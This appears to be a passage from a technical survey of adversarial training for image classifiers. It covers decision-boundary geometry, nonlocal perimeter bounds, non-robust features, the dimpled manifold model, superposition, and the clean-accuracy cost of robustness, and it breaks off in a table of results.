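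Dividing the probability in the strips by their width gives a quantity that behaves like the length of the boundary when ε is small. Mathematicians call it a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary. It is weighted by the data, so a long boundary through a region with no data can have a smaller perimeter than a short one through a region with a lot of data.

The gradient and curvature penalties only approximate adversarial training, but this identity is exact for every budget and distance measure, and for both finite samples and continuous distributions. However, it applies to the number of errors, whereas networks train on a smooth loss, and the theorems that follow from it allow the classifier to be any region. Bungert and colleagues show that, under ℓ2 attacks, at least one of the best regions has a smooth boundary, even if the Bayes boundary is rough.

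### Choosing among equally accurate classifiers

Wherever the densities ρ₀ and ρ₁ are equal, both labels give the same ordinary risk, so the Bayes classifier can assign either one. This includes every place with no data, where both densities are zero. For example, if class 0 has one data point at −1 and class 1 has one at 1, any threshold between them labels both correctly. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.9 also requires every point within 0.9 of a data point to get that data point's label, so the threshold must lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

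Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, work out what happens as ε approaches zero. If the densities are continuous, the perimeter approaches

∫ over the boundary of A of (ρ₀ + ρ₁),

which is the length of the boundary, or its area in higher dimensions, weighted by the density of the data. If several Bayes classifiers exist, adversarial training selects one with the smallest weighted perimeter, given a mild condition on the smoothness of its boundary. At very small budgets the ordinary risk decides first, and the perimeter only breaks ties.

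For example, suppose that the labels between −1 and 1 are coin flips and the density of the data there is proportional to 1 + x². Every threshold a in this interval has the same ordinary risk. The amount of data within ε of a is proportional to 2ε(1 + a²) + 2ε³/3, and half of it counts towards the perimeter. Adversarial training therefore puts the threshold at zero, where data are scarcest.

The result is less secure for densities that jump. In one of Bungert and Stinson's examples, labels are again coin flips between −1 and 1, where the total density is 4/16. To the left, the density is 3/16 and all the data belong to class 0. To the right, it is 5/16 and all the data belong to class 1. Bungert and Stinson conclude that training selects a threshold at −1 because the density is lower on its left, but adding up the errors gives a different answer. A threshold at 0 has an adversarial risk of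 4/16 + 4ε/16. For only the sparser data to lie within ε of the threshold, it would have to move to −1 − ε, where it mislabels more of class 0 and the adversarial risk rises to 4/16 + 6ε/16. Continuous densities avoid this problem because a boundary can have its limiting weight without moving.

The attack's norm also affects which boundary training selects. Where the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the unit vector ν, an ℓ2 attack of size ε can cross it from a distance of up to ε, but an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can cross it from up to ε‖ν‖₁, where ‖ν‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of ν. In 784 dimensions, the ℓ∞ distance is 28 times as large for a boundary that depends equally on every pixel as for one that depends on a single pixel. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours boundaries that depend on few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk,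 Garreau and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar preference for sparse input gradients in two-layer ReLU networks, so the effect is not confined to unrestricted classifiers.

### How the boundary moves as the budget grows

When the Bayes classifier is unique, adversarial training with a positive perturbation budget can only move the decision boundary away from the Bayes boundary. *Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) describes the direction and speed of this movement for ℓ2 attacks.

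Imagine pushing a small patch of the boundary outwards. This protects some inputs of class 1 at the inner edge of the strip and exposes some of class 0 at the outer edge. At the best position the two amounts are equal. In one dimension, if the region labelled 1 ends at b, the condition is

ρ₁(b − ε) = ρ₀(b + ε).

In higher dimensions, the inner and outer edges of a curved strip also differ in size, so the condition includes a correction for curvature:

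ρ₁(x − εν) Π(1 − εκᵢ) = ρ₀(x + εν) Π(1 + εκᵢ).

Here ν is the unit vector pointing straight out of the region at x, and the κᵢ are the principal curvatures of the boundary, which are positive for a ball.

For a small budget, the boundary moves outwards at a speed, per unit of ε, of

v = −(∂ρ + ρ Σκᵢ) / ∂(ρ₀ − ρ₁),

where ∂ is the rate of change in the outward direction. (García Trillos and Murray print the denominator with the classes reversed, which would make a disc grow. Their own example of a ball has it shrinking.)

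The first term in the numerator moves the boundary towards places with less data. The second pulls in bulges and fills in dents. The denominator measures how quickly the labels become clear away from the boundary, and the more quickly they do, the less the boundary moves. Adding ε times the density-weighted perimeter to the ordinary risk produces the same initial movement.

The downhill term also works without curvature. Let class 0 make up 70% of the data and follow a normal distribution centred at −1, and let class 1 make up 30% and be centred at 1, both with standard deviation 1. The balance condition puts the threshold at

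log(7/3) / (2(1 − ε)).

The threshold is 0.42 for the Bayes classifier, 0.47 at ε = 0.1 and 0.85 at ε = 0.5. As ε grows, it moves further into the rarer class, where fewer inputs need protection from perturbations. If the classes were equally common, it would stay at zero.

In one dimension, García Trillos and Murray prove that following this movement from the Bayes boundary leads to the best possible classifier for budgets up to some positive value. In higher dimensions, their proof requires the boundary to stay smooth as it moves.

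Measurements on trained networks agree with the prediction that boundaries become flatter. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the boundary of CIFAR-10 networks around 100 test images and measured its curvature for 50 of them. After adversarial training, the boundary was flatter and further from the images. The training method affected both properties much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. But a flatter and more distant boundary is not necessarily closer to the true one, and nobody knows where the true boundary is for photographs.

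### A disc and a straight line

A disc shows how adversarial training can move a boundary that was already right. Let the true region for class 1 be a disc of radius 1 in the plane. Near its edge, at distance r from the centre, let the densities be

ρ₁ = 1 − 2(r − 1) and ρ₀ = 1 + 2(r − 1).

They are equal at r = 1 and sum to 2 everywhere near the edge, so there is no downhill direction and only curvature can move the boundary.

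Suppose the classifier is a disc of radius R and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The attacker can fool the classifier on inputs of class 1 beyond R − ε and on inputs of class 0 within R + ε. At the best radius, the density of each class multiplied by the radius of its circle must balance:

(3 − 2(R − ε))(R − ε) = (2(R + ε) − 1)(R + ε).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

R² − R + ε² + ε/2 = 0.

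For ε = 0.1, the solution near 1 is R = (1 + √0.76)/2, or about 0.936. The table gives the best radius for other values of ε.

| Budget ε | Best radius | Distance from the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.936 | 0.064 |

The disc shrinks because the outer edge of the strip is longer than the inner edge. At R = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is 22% longer, while the density of class 0 at the outer edge equals the density of class 1 at the inner edge (both are 1.2). Shrinking the disc slightly therefore protects more inputs of class 0 than it exposes of class 1.

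A straight boundary has no such imbalance. With densities 1 − 2x and 1 + 2x on either side of x = 0, the balance condition becomes 1 − 2(b − ε) = 1 + 2(b + ε). This gives b = 0, so adversarial training does not move this boundary at any budget for which the formulas apply.

The shift in the disc reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Between radii 0.936 and 1, the trained classifier assigns label 0 even though class 1 is more likely, but the probability of class 1 is at most 57% throughout that ring.

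### How far can the boundary move?

Rachel Morris, Ryan Murray and Kerrek Stinson bound the movement in general in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (October 2026). They use the Hausdorff distance between two regions, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the space, they prove that the distance between the adversarially trained region and the Bayes region is at most

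- a constant times ε, if the Bayes boundary is smooth;
- a constant times √ε, if it has corners.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The classifier may be any region, and training finds the exact minimum of the adversarial risk.
- The class densities are continuous, and near the Bayes boundary they change at a limited rate.
- The total density is positive everywhere.
- The gap between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. This makes the Bayes classifier unique.
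- The Bayes boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp cusps.

The result covers attacks in any norm, but which boundaries count as smooth depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a cube aligned with the pixel axes counts as smooth because the ℓ∞ ball is also a cube aligned with those axes.

When the trained boundary is smooth and the attack is ℓ2, the argument starts from the point of the trained region furthest outside the Bayes region. The boundary cannot be strongly dented there, or a neighbouring point would lie further out. The balance condition then requires the ratio ρ₁/ρ₀ at that point to be at least 1 minus a multiple of ε. But this ratio falls steadily with distance from the Bayes region, so the point can be at most a multiple of ε away. The full proof avoids assuming smoothness by showing that if the trained boundary lay too far out, cutting a ball out of the region would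 lower the adversarial risk.

The boundary can move farther at corners because clipping them shortens it considerably. In the plane, clipping a corner back by a distance r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces adversarial risk by about εr. It also mislabels an area of about r², where the density gap is about r, so ordinary risk rises by about r³. The reduction and the increase balance when r is about √ε. The bound for smooth boundaries is also the best possible, since the radius in the disc example changes by about ε/2.

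These bounds are much stronger than the earlier ones. In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) proved that the distance shrinks at least as fast as ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, and expected the true rate to be ε. In ten dimensions, halving their bound on the distance requires dividing the budget ε by 4,096. Halving the new bound requires dividing ε by 2 if the boundary is smooth and by 4 if it has corners.

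The constants still depend on the dimension d. For smooth boundaries, Morris, Murray and Stinson give a constant that grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the densities stay fixed. An example in García Trillos and Murray's paper suggests that this growth is real. The data are uniform in the unit ball, and the probability of class 0 at each point is its distance from the centre, so the Bayes region for class 1 is the ball of radius 1/2. As the budget increases from zero, the radius of this region starts to shrink at a rate of d − 1. In 784 dimensions, the region would vanish at a budget of about 0.0006 if it kept shrinking at that rate.

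Moving the boundary that far would barely affect accuracy, because in 784 dimensions a ball of half the radius contains almost none of the volume. The Hausdorff distance counts a misplaced boundary the same whether the region around it contains many data points or almost none. It measures geometric accuracy, which can differ greatly from classification accuracy.

### How many samples does the guarantee need?

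With finite data, training minimises the adversarial risk on the sample, so the result depends on how well the sample covers the space. Morris, Murray and Stinson prove the same bounds for this case, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples must be at least about

- ε^(−3d/2) for a boundary with corners;
- slightly more than ε^(−2d) for a smooth boundary.

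The smooth case needs more samples because it gives a tighter bound. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10²⁰ samples for the smooth case and 10¹⁵ for the other. Morris, Murray and Stinson expect that about ε^(−d) samples would be enough, since training needs data in every ball of radius ε, and they attribute the excess to their proof technique. Their estimate would still require 10¹⁰ samples in this example.

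The finite-data theorem also requires both classes to have a density above some positive minimum throughout the domain, so any input can have either label. This assumption suits noisy measurements better than photographs, since hardly anyone would label a clear picture of a truck as a dog.

Training may also miss the minimum in practice. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) point out that Danskin's theorem justifies the usual gradient step only if each input has a single worst perturbation. They consider this assumption too strong for most applications and derive formulas that could lead to more rigorous algorithms.

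### When adversarial training could help

Besides choosing among tied classifiers, adversarial training could get closer to the truth than ordinary training by making better use of a limited sample. (The trade-off theorems for restricted model classes, such as linear classifiers, concern a different problem: the class may contain no classifier that is both accurate and robust.)

The identity of Bungert and colleagues suggests how adversarial training could improve on ordinary training when the sample is limited. Suppose one training point has the wrong label 1 and sits among correctly labelled points of class 0. Ordinary training that can choose any region reduces its training error by drawing a small island of label 1 around the point. In adversarial training, an island with a radius below ε brings no benefit, because the attacker can push the point out of it. A larger island prevents this,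 but the attacker can then push any class 0 point within 2ε of the mislabelled point into the island. The island therefore lowers the adversarial risk only if there are no class 0 points within that distance.

Training with a budget of ε therefore suppresses details of the boundary that depend on isolated examples, if other training points lie within 2ε of them. This could bring the boundary closer to the true one when labels are noisy and the data are dense. It would do little for photographs if the training images are too sparse to have close neighbours, as Jin and Rinard's calculations for CIFAR-10 suggest.

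### Data on a thin manifold

The distance bounds assume that the density is positive everywhere, and Bungert and Stinson's selection theorem assumes that the total density stays above some positive minimum in the domain it covers. Data on a thin manifold violate both assumptions. Both classes have zero density off the manifold, so every way of extending the labels into the surrounding space is equally accurate, and there is no true boundary there for adversarial training to approach.

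The identity still holds for such data, and it favours some extensions over others. Suppose the data lie evenly along a horizontal line in the plane, with class 0 to the left of zero and class 1 to the right. A straight boundary through zero at an angle θ to the line labels every data point correctly. A data point at position x is |x| sin θ away from this boundary, so an ℓ2 attack can move it across if |x| is less than ε/sin θ. The perimeter is therefore proportional to 1/sin θ. It is about five times as large at 11°, the angle in the earlier example with two data points, as at a right angle.

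Among these boundaries, adversarial training selects the one that crosses the data at a right angle, so the classifier's gradient points along the line. This agrees with the geometric explanation, but only near the data, because the boundary's position doesn't affect the adversarial risk where the boundary is more than ε from every data point.

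## Can the gain in robustness be explained without the data manifold?

Several accounts explain the gain without treating the manifold as its cause, but most of them describe the same fragile directions in other terms. They differ mainly on whether those directions help a network classify ordinary images. If they do, adversarial training removes something useful, rather than a by-product of training that the network could lose without becoming less accurate on those images.

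### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are fragile because they learn real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, however faint.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if y f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if

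E[ min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ) ]

is also positive. Suppose y f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The feature predicts the label of ordinary images, but under attack its average is −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. On this account, adversarial training works by making such features unprofitable to learn.

Ilyas and colleagues calculate the effect for two normally distributed classes with opposite means μ and −μ and the same variances. The best ordinary classifier gives direction i a weight of μᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the variance within each class. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, ℓ2 adversarial training with a small budget still learns the right μ but replaces sᵢ with the larger value

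sᵢ/2 + 1/λ + √(sᵢ/λ + sᵢ²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. At λ = 10, a direction with variance 1 keeps 84% of its weight and a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 7%.

The squared-gradient penalty has almost the same effect in linear regression, and it shrinks the weights most in the low-variance directions that Haldar and colleagues call off-manifold. The geometric and feature accounts therefore predict the same change in this model. But the lost weight was useful, because even a small difference between the class means predicts the label well when the images vary even less in that direction.

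### Training on deliberately wrong labels

The main evidence for non-robust features is an experiment in which almost every training label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network predict that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. An image that still looks like a dog might now have the label "frog".
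4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

When Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. When every class had a fixed target, such as "frog" for all dogs, it reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed targets rule out a simpler explanation, namely that the network learns from visible features the attack has nudged slightly towards the target. This could happen with random targets, because a visible feature starts out unrelated to the new label and a slight nudge could make it useful. With fixed targets, visible features still predict the original class after a small perturbation, so a network that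 relied on them would get the test images wrong.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the adjusted images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy at the same budget was 0% after ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% after adversarial training.

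Since ordinary training starts from random weights in both cases, what remains of those weights after training cannot be the whole cause of fragility. But the adjusted images also lie on a different manifold from the originals, so the result does not rule out a geometric cause.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that this robustness is smaller under stronger attacks. Against AutoAttack, a network trained on such a dataset had 18.9% accuracy at the same ℓ2 budget and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

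They also question whether non-robust features should count as features. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version by supervised learning and by three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned, as a fraction of its accuracy after training on the original images. The lowest fraction across methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

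Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because a pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is in the data even if models trained by other methods don't use it.

### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain no such patterns. His attack pushes one network towards a target class while keeping ten other networks' predictions correct. He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. In the table, "shifted labels" are the wrong classes that match the visible content of the training images.

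| Attack | Fools the original network | Also fools a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the original network almost as often as PGD's do, but they rarely fool other networks and are rarely useful for training them. A network trained on the perturbed images learns to associate their visible content with the wrong labels, so its accuracy on the true labels is below chance.

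He suggests that an ordinary perturbation has an on-manifold part, which carries real features, and a random off-manifold part, which his attack is designed to isolate. If that is right, both accounts are partly true. But he did not measure how much of his perturbations lay in a tangent space, so the link to the manifold is a conjecture.

He also built a dataset in which fragility doesn't come from faint patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9, but a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image at 0.01. The ResNet was still robust after one epoch, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. The noise also varies in every direction, so no direction is strictly off the manifold.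 So neither non-robust features nor untrained off-manifold weights can explain all fragility.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause. They argue that fixing every "bug" would still leave networks fragile as long as useful non-robust features remain. They add that Nakkiran's result is further evidence of a link between features and transfer, the tendency of an attack on one network to fool others, because networks also learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

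### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers an account based on the decision boundary. It divides ordinary training into two phases. The boundary first moves quickly to a position close to the manifold and "clings" to it, then slowly develops shallow dimples that bend it to the correct side of each group of training images.

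The decision boundary stays close to the manifold because that makes the labels easier to fit. If the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, a shallow bend in the boundary is enough to change a label, so the boundary can separate neighbouring images of different classes without sharp turns. This steepness also makes the network easy to attack.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the decision boundary, which fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model but is weak evidence for clinging, because the distance was already small before training.

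In this model, adversarial training only deepens the dimples. If each adversarial example lies a short way off the manifold, the boundary has to bend past that example, so an attacker must move an input further to cross the boundary. The distance to the boundary *along* the manifold hardly changes.

Deeper dimples should make gradients more aligned with the manifold. If the network is roughly linear near an image, the gradient's on-manifold and off-manifold parts are inversely proportional to the distances to the boundary in those directions. Suppose the boundary is 1 unit away off the manifold and 10 units away along it. The alignment is then 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.10. If deeper dimples increase the off-manifold distance to 5, the alignment rises to 5/√(5² + 10²), or about 0.45. The dimpled manifold model and the geometric explanation therefore both predict more aligned gradients, and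 the increase that Bordt and colleagues measured supports both.

Nobody appears to have published a critique dedicated to the model. The closest is an objection by Ilyas and colleagues to Tanay and Griffin's theory of tilted boundaries, which also lie close to the data. In that theory, adversarial examples result from overfitting, but the wrong-label experiment shows that perturbations contain information that applies to new images.

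Shamir and colleagues interpret the experiment geometrically, using cats and guacamole as the two classes. We can place the manifold at height 0 and suppose that the first network predicts "cat" above its decision boundary.

- The boundary runs at height −ε beneath the cats and at +ε above the guacamole images.
- The attack pushes the cats down to −2ε and the guacamole images up to 2ε, and each image takes the opposite label.
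- The second network's boundary clings to these displaced images, then bends to run ε above the lowered cats and ε below the raised guacamole images.

That puts the second boundary at −ε and +ε, like the first. An unaltered cat at height 0 lies above this boundary, so the second network labels the cat correctly without having learned any hidden pattern of cats.

The argument depends on how the second network's boundary bends, because a flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the displaced images but would pass exactly through the unaltered ones. Nakkiran's result is a further difficulty. The picture has a single off-manifold direction, so the second network should learn from any perturbation that crosses the first network's boundary. Nakkiran's perturbations crossed that boundary, but the second network did not learn from them. The model needs to explain why networks share some off-manifold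 directions and not others, and Shamir and colleagues leave the problem of transfer open.

They regard their model as complementary to non-robust features, which they associate with off-manifold directions. Nakkiran puts the features on the manifold instead.

### Superposition

A third account concerns superposition in the network's hidden layers. Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a sum of directions, each representing one concept, or "feature". (Features here are directions in a hidden layer, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define them as functions of the image.) Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

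Normally this interference is small because an ordinary image activates few features, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker can change each feature's input by 0.05. Changing the feature's own input moves its value by 0.05, but changing the other 100 inputs in the right directions adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network represents. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dropped temporarily when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

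Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the robust network had half the average interference of the ordinary one. But robust networks often withstood attacks better than expected from their superposition alone, so adversarial training must have changed something else, perhaps how the features overlap.

The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s for ImageNet. These autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and their errors were smaller on networks with stronger adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis infer that those networks have less superposition. But the errors might also be smaller because the activations of robust networks vary in fewer directions, which could happen without less superposition.

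In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) isolate the mechanism more cleanly. Their synthetic network compresses evidence for k classes into m dimensions and predicts the class with the most evidence. The true class can always be computed, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the prediction without changing the true class. With m = k, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With m smaller than k, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92.

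The experiment also suggests that attacks transfer between networks because the networks arrange classes in similar ways. When classes occurred independently in the data, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in line with the overlaps between classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This is partly a matter of algebra, because when ten scores all depend on two numbers, an attack cannot change one score alone. The result shows that attacks follow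 the overlaps between classes, but not how much of the network's fragility is caused by superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is *sufficient* for fragility. It is not necessary, because a linear model with a single output has no superposition and can still be fragile, as in the earlier example with two data points. They also expect these perturbations to lie mostly off the manifold, since natural images do not activate features in the same combinations. Superposition could therefore be one cause of off-manifold sensitivity.

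### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove that networks can become fragile without superposition. In their model, each input has d dimensions and is a sum of about k elements from a dictionary of d perpendicular directions, plus optional noise:

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of M are the dictionary elements, and z contains the amount of each, where most amounts are zero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of these amounts, w\*ᵀz. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learns the labels by gradient descent.

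"Feature Purification" proves that, when each input combines only k of d dictionary elements, ordinary training reaches almost perfect clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and weight decay. Many neurons learn one element well, but each also picks up a "dense mixture", a tiny amount of nearly all the others, because every step of gradient descent adds whatever correlates with the label on average. The mixture barely affects the output on an ordinary input, which contains few elements. A perturbation along the mixture changes all d elements slightly, and their effects on the output add up.

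Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the rest of each weight vector almost unchanged. In the theorem, the cosine between a typical neuron's weights before and after adversarial training approaches 1 as d grows. The resulting network is robust to any ℓ2 perturbation of the size that made the ordinary one fail. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that most neurons in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 kept similar weights while robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%.

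The network's robustness depends on its nonlinearity. Inputs have a length of about 1. Ignoring constants, no linear classifier withstands perturbations of length 1/√d, but a network that ignores very small amounts of each element can withstand perturbations of length approaching 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 28, these lengths are 0.01 and 0.19.

The damaging perturbation fits both main accounts. It points along Mw\*, so it changes the sum that determines the label, which makes that sum a useful but non-robust feature. It is also mostly off-manifold. Near a given input, the data vary only in the amounts of its k elements, and only about k/d of the perturbation, or 0.3% in this example, lies in those directions. Yet different inputs use different elements, so training affects every direction and itself creates the off-manifold sensitivity, as in Haldar and colleagues' cluster model.

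### Plain smoothness

The simplest alternative explanation is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to all changes in its input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) support a view of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that errors under attack and errors under random noise come from the same weakness, so reducing one should reduce the other.

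The alignment measurements on MNIST32 and CIFAR-10 rule out uniform smoothing, but the smaller gradient could still cause the robustness, with the better alignment a side effect. Two earlier results favour this explanation. Jin and Rinard's penalties made networks fairly robust with almost no information about the manifold, and aligning the gradient without making it smaller barely improved robustness.

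A network's alignment limits how much off-manifold smoothing alone can shorten its gradient. An ordinary MNIST32 network has an alignment of 0.31, so removing the whole off-manifold part would shorten the gradient to 31% of its length. Any greater reduction must come partly from lower sensitivity along the manifold.

Smoothness is also an imperfect guide to robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) compared small Fashion-MNIST networks adversarially trained at different budgets. The networks' robust accuracies differed substantially, but during a PGD attack their losses rose in a similar way and their gradient directions were similarly stable from step to step. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small architecture. Also, the "geometry" in the title refers to the attack's path, not the data.

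### Which accounts are compatible, and what would decide between the others?

Most of these mechanisms can operate together. Leftover weights, dense mixtures and superposition are different sources of off-manifold sensitivity, and dimples are the effect of that sensitivity on the decision boundary. The explanations based on smoothness and geometry are also compatible. The network resists attack because its gradient is shorter, and much of that shortening can happen without reducing accuracy because the data lie near a manifold.

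The non-robust feature account and the dimpled manifold model conflict over the wrong-label experiment. Repeating it with digits projected onto a flat subspace, as in Melamed and colleagues' work, could decide between them. The attack would move images only at right angles to the subspace. Unaltered test images have no component in those directions, so no pattern there can predict their labels. If a network trained on the attacked, wrongly labelled images still classified the test images correctly, the dimpled manifold reading would be right. If it failed, but succeeded after training on on-manifold perturbations, the useful non-robust features would lie on the manifold, as Nakkiran suggests.

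Varying weight decay could show whether superposition or leftover weights matter more. Melamed and colleagues found that weight decay makes the decision boundary cross the data more steeply, which should increase robustness. Stevinson and colleagues found that very strong weight decay crowds a vision transformer's features into fewer dimensions, from 29 to 6 in their experiment, and they expect this to make the network more fragile. They measured the structure of the attacks, so deciding between the two explanations would require measuring robust accuracy as weight decay increases, with clean accuracy held roughly constant.

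Researchers could separate the effects of smoothness and alignment by training networks whose gradients have the same length and curvature but differ in how much of the gradient lies along the data manifold. If these networks were equally robust, alignment would be a by-product of adversarial training rather than a cause of robustness.

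## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost, and why?

Adversarially trained image classifiers are on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks with the same architecture. This gap depends on the dataset and the attack, and grows with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks fit their training images almost perfectly and lose accuracy only on new ones, so a shortage of data probably explains much of the gap. Extra data has reduced the gap but not eliminated it.

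The drop in clean accuracy is also a test of the geometric explanation, because removing only off-manifold sensitivity should not reduce clean accuracy. Any drop must come from something else, such as lower sensitivity along the manifold or worse predictions between the training images.

### The cost across published models

Measuring the drop in clean accuracy requires an ordinary network for comparison, and papers on robustness seldom report one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) addresses this for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For each model, Bunzel looked for the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. About half of the models had no such figure, and for most of these Bunzel used a related architecture instead.

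| Dataset and attack | Models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Mean loss, with stand-ins | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

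The figure of 17.47 points for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts at 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies the stand-in has 95.34% accuracy, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for it on CIFAR-10. A similar network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make this model's loss 5.6 points.

Even the exact matches are rough, because the baselines come from many papers and code libraries. Bunzel's baseline for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 93.02%, but Hou and Liu (2026) trained one to 95.09% in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models also used extra training data, which most of the baselines probably did not. Both problems make the drop in clean accuracy look smaller than it is.

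The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attacks has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model of any architecture reaches 99.50% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the most robust model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, against 91.00% clean accuracy for the best ordinary model. The adversarially trained models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### The cost at different budgets

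Hou and Liu avoid the baseline problem by training a ResNet-18 with the same procedure at five ℓ∞ budgets. The table shows clean accuracy on three datasets and, in the last column, CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
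| 0 (ordinary) | 95.09% | 75.42% | 60.40% | 0.00% |
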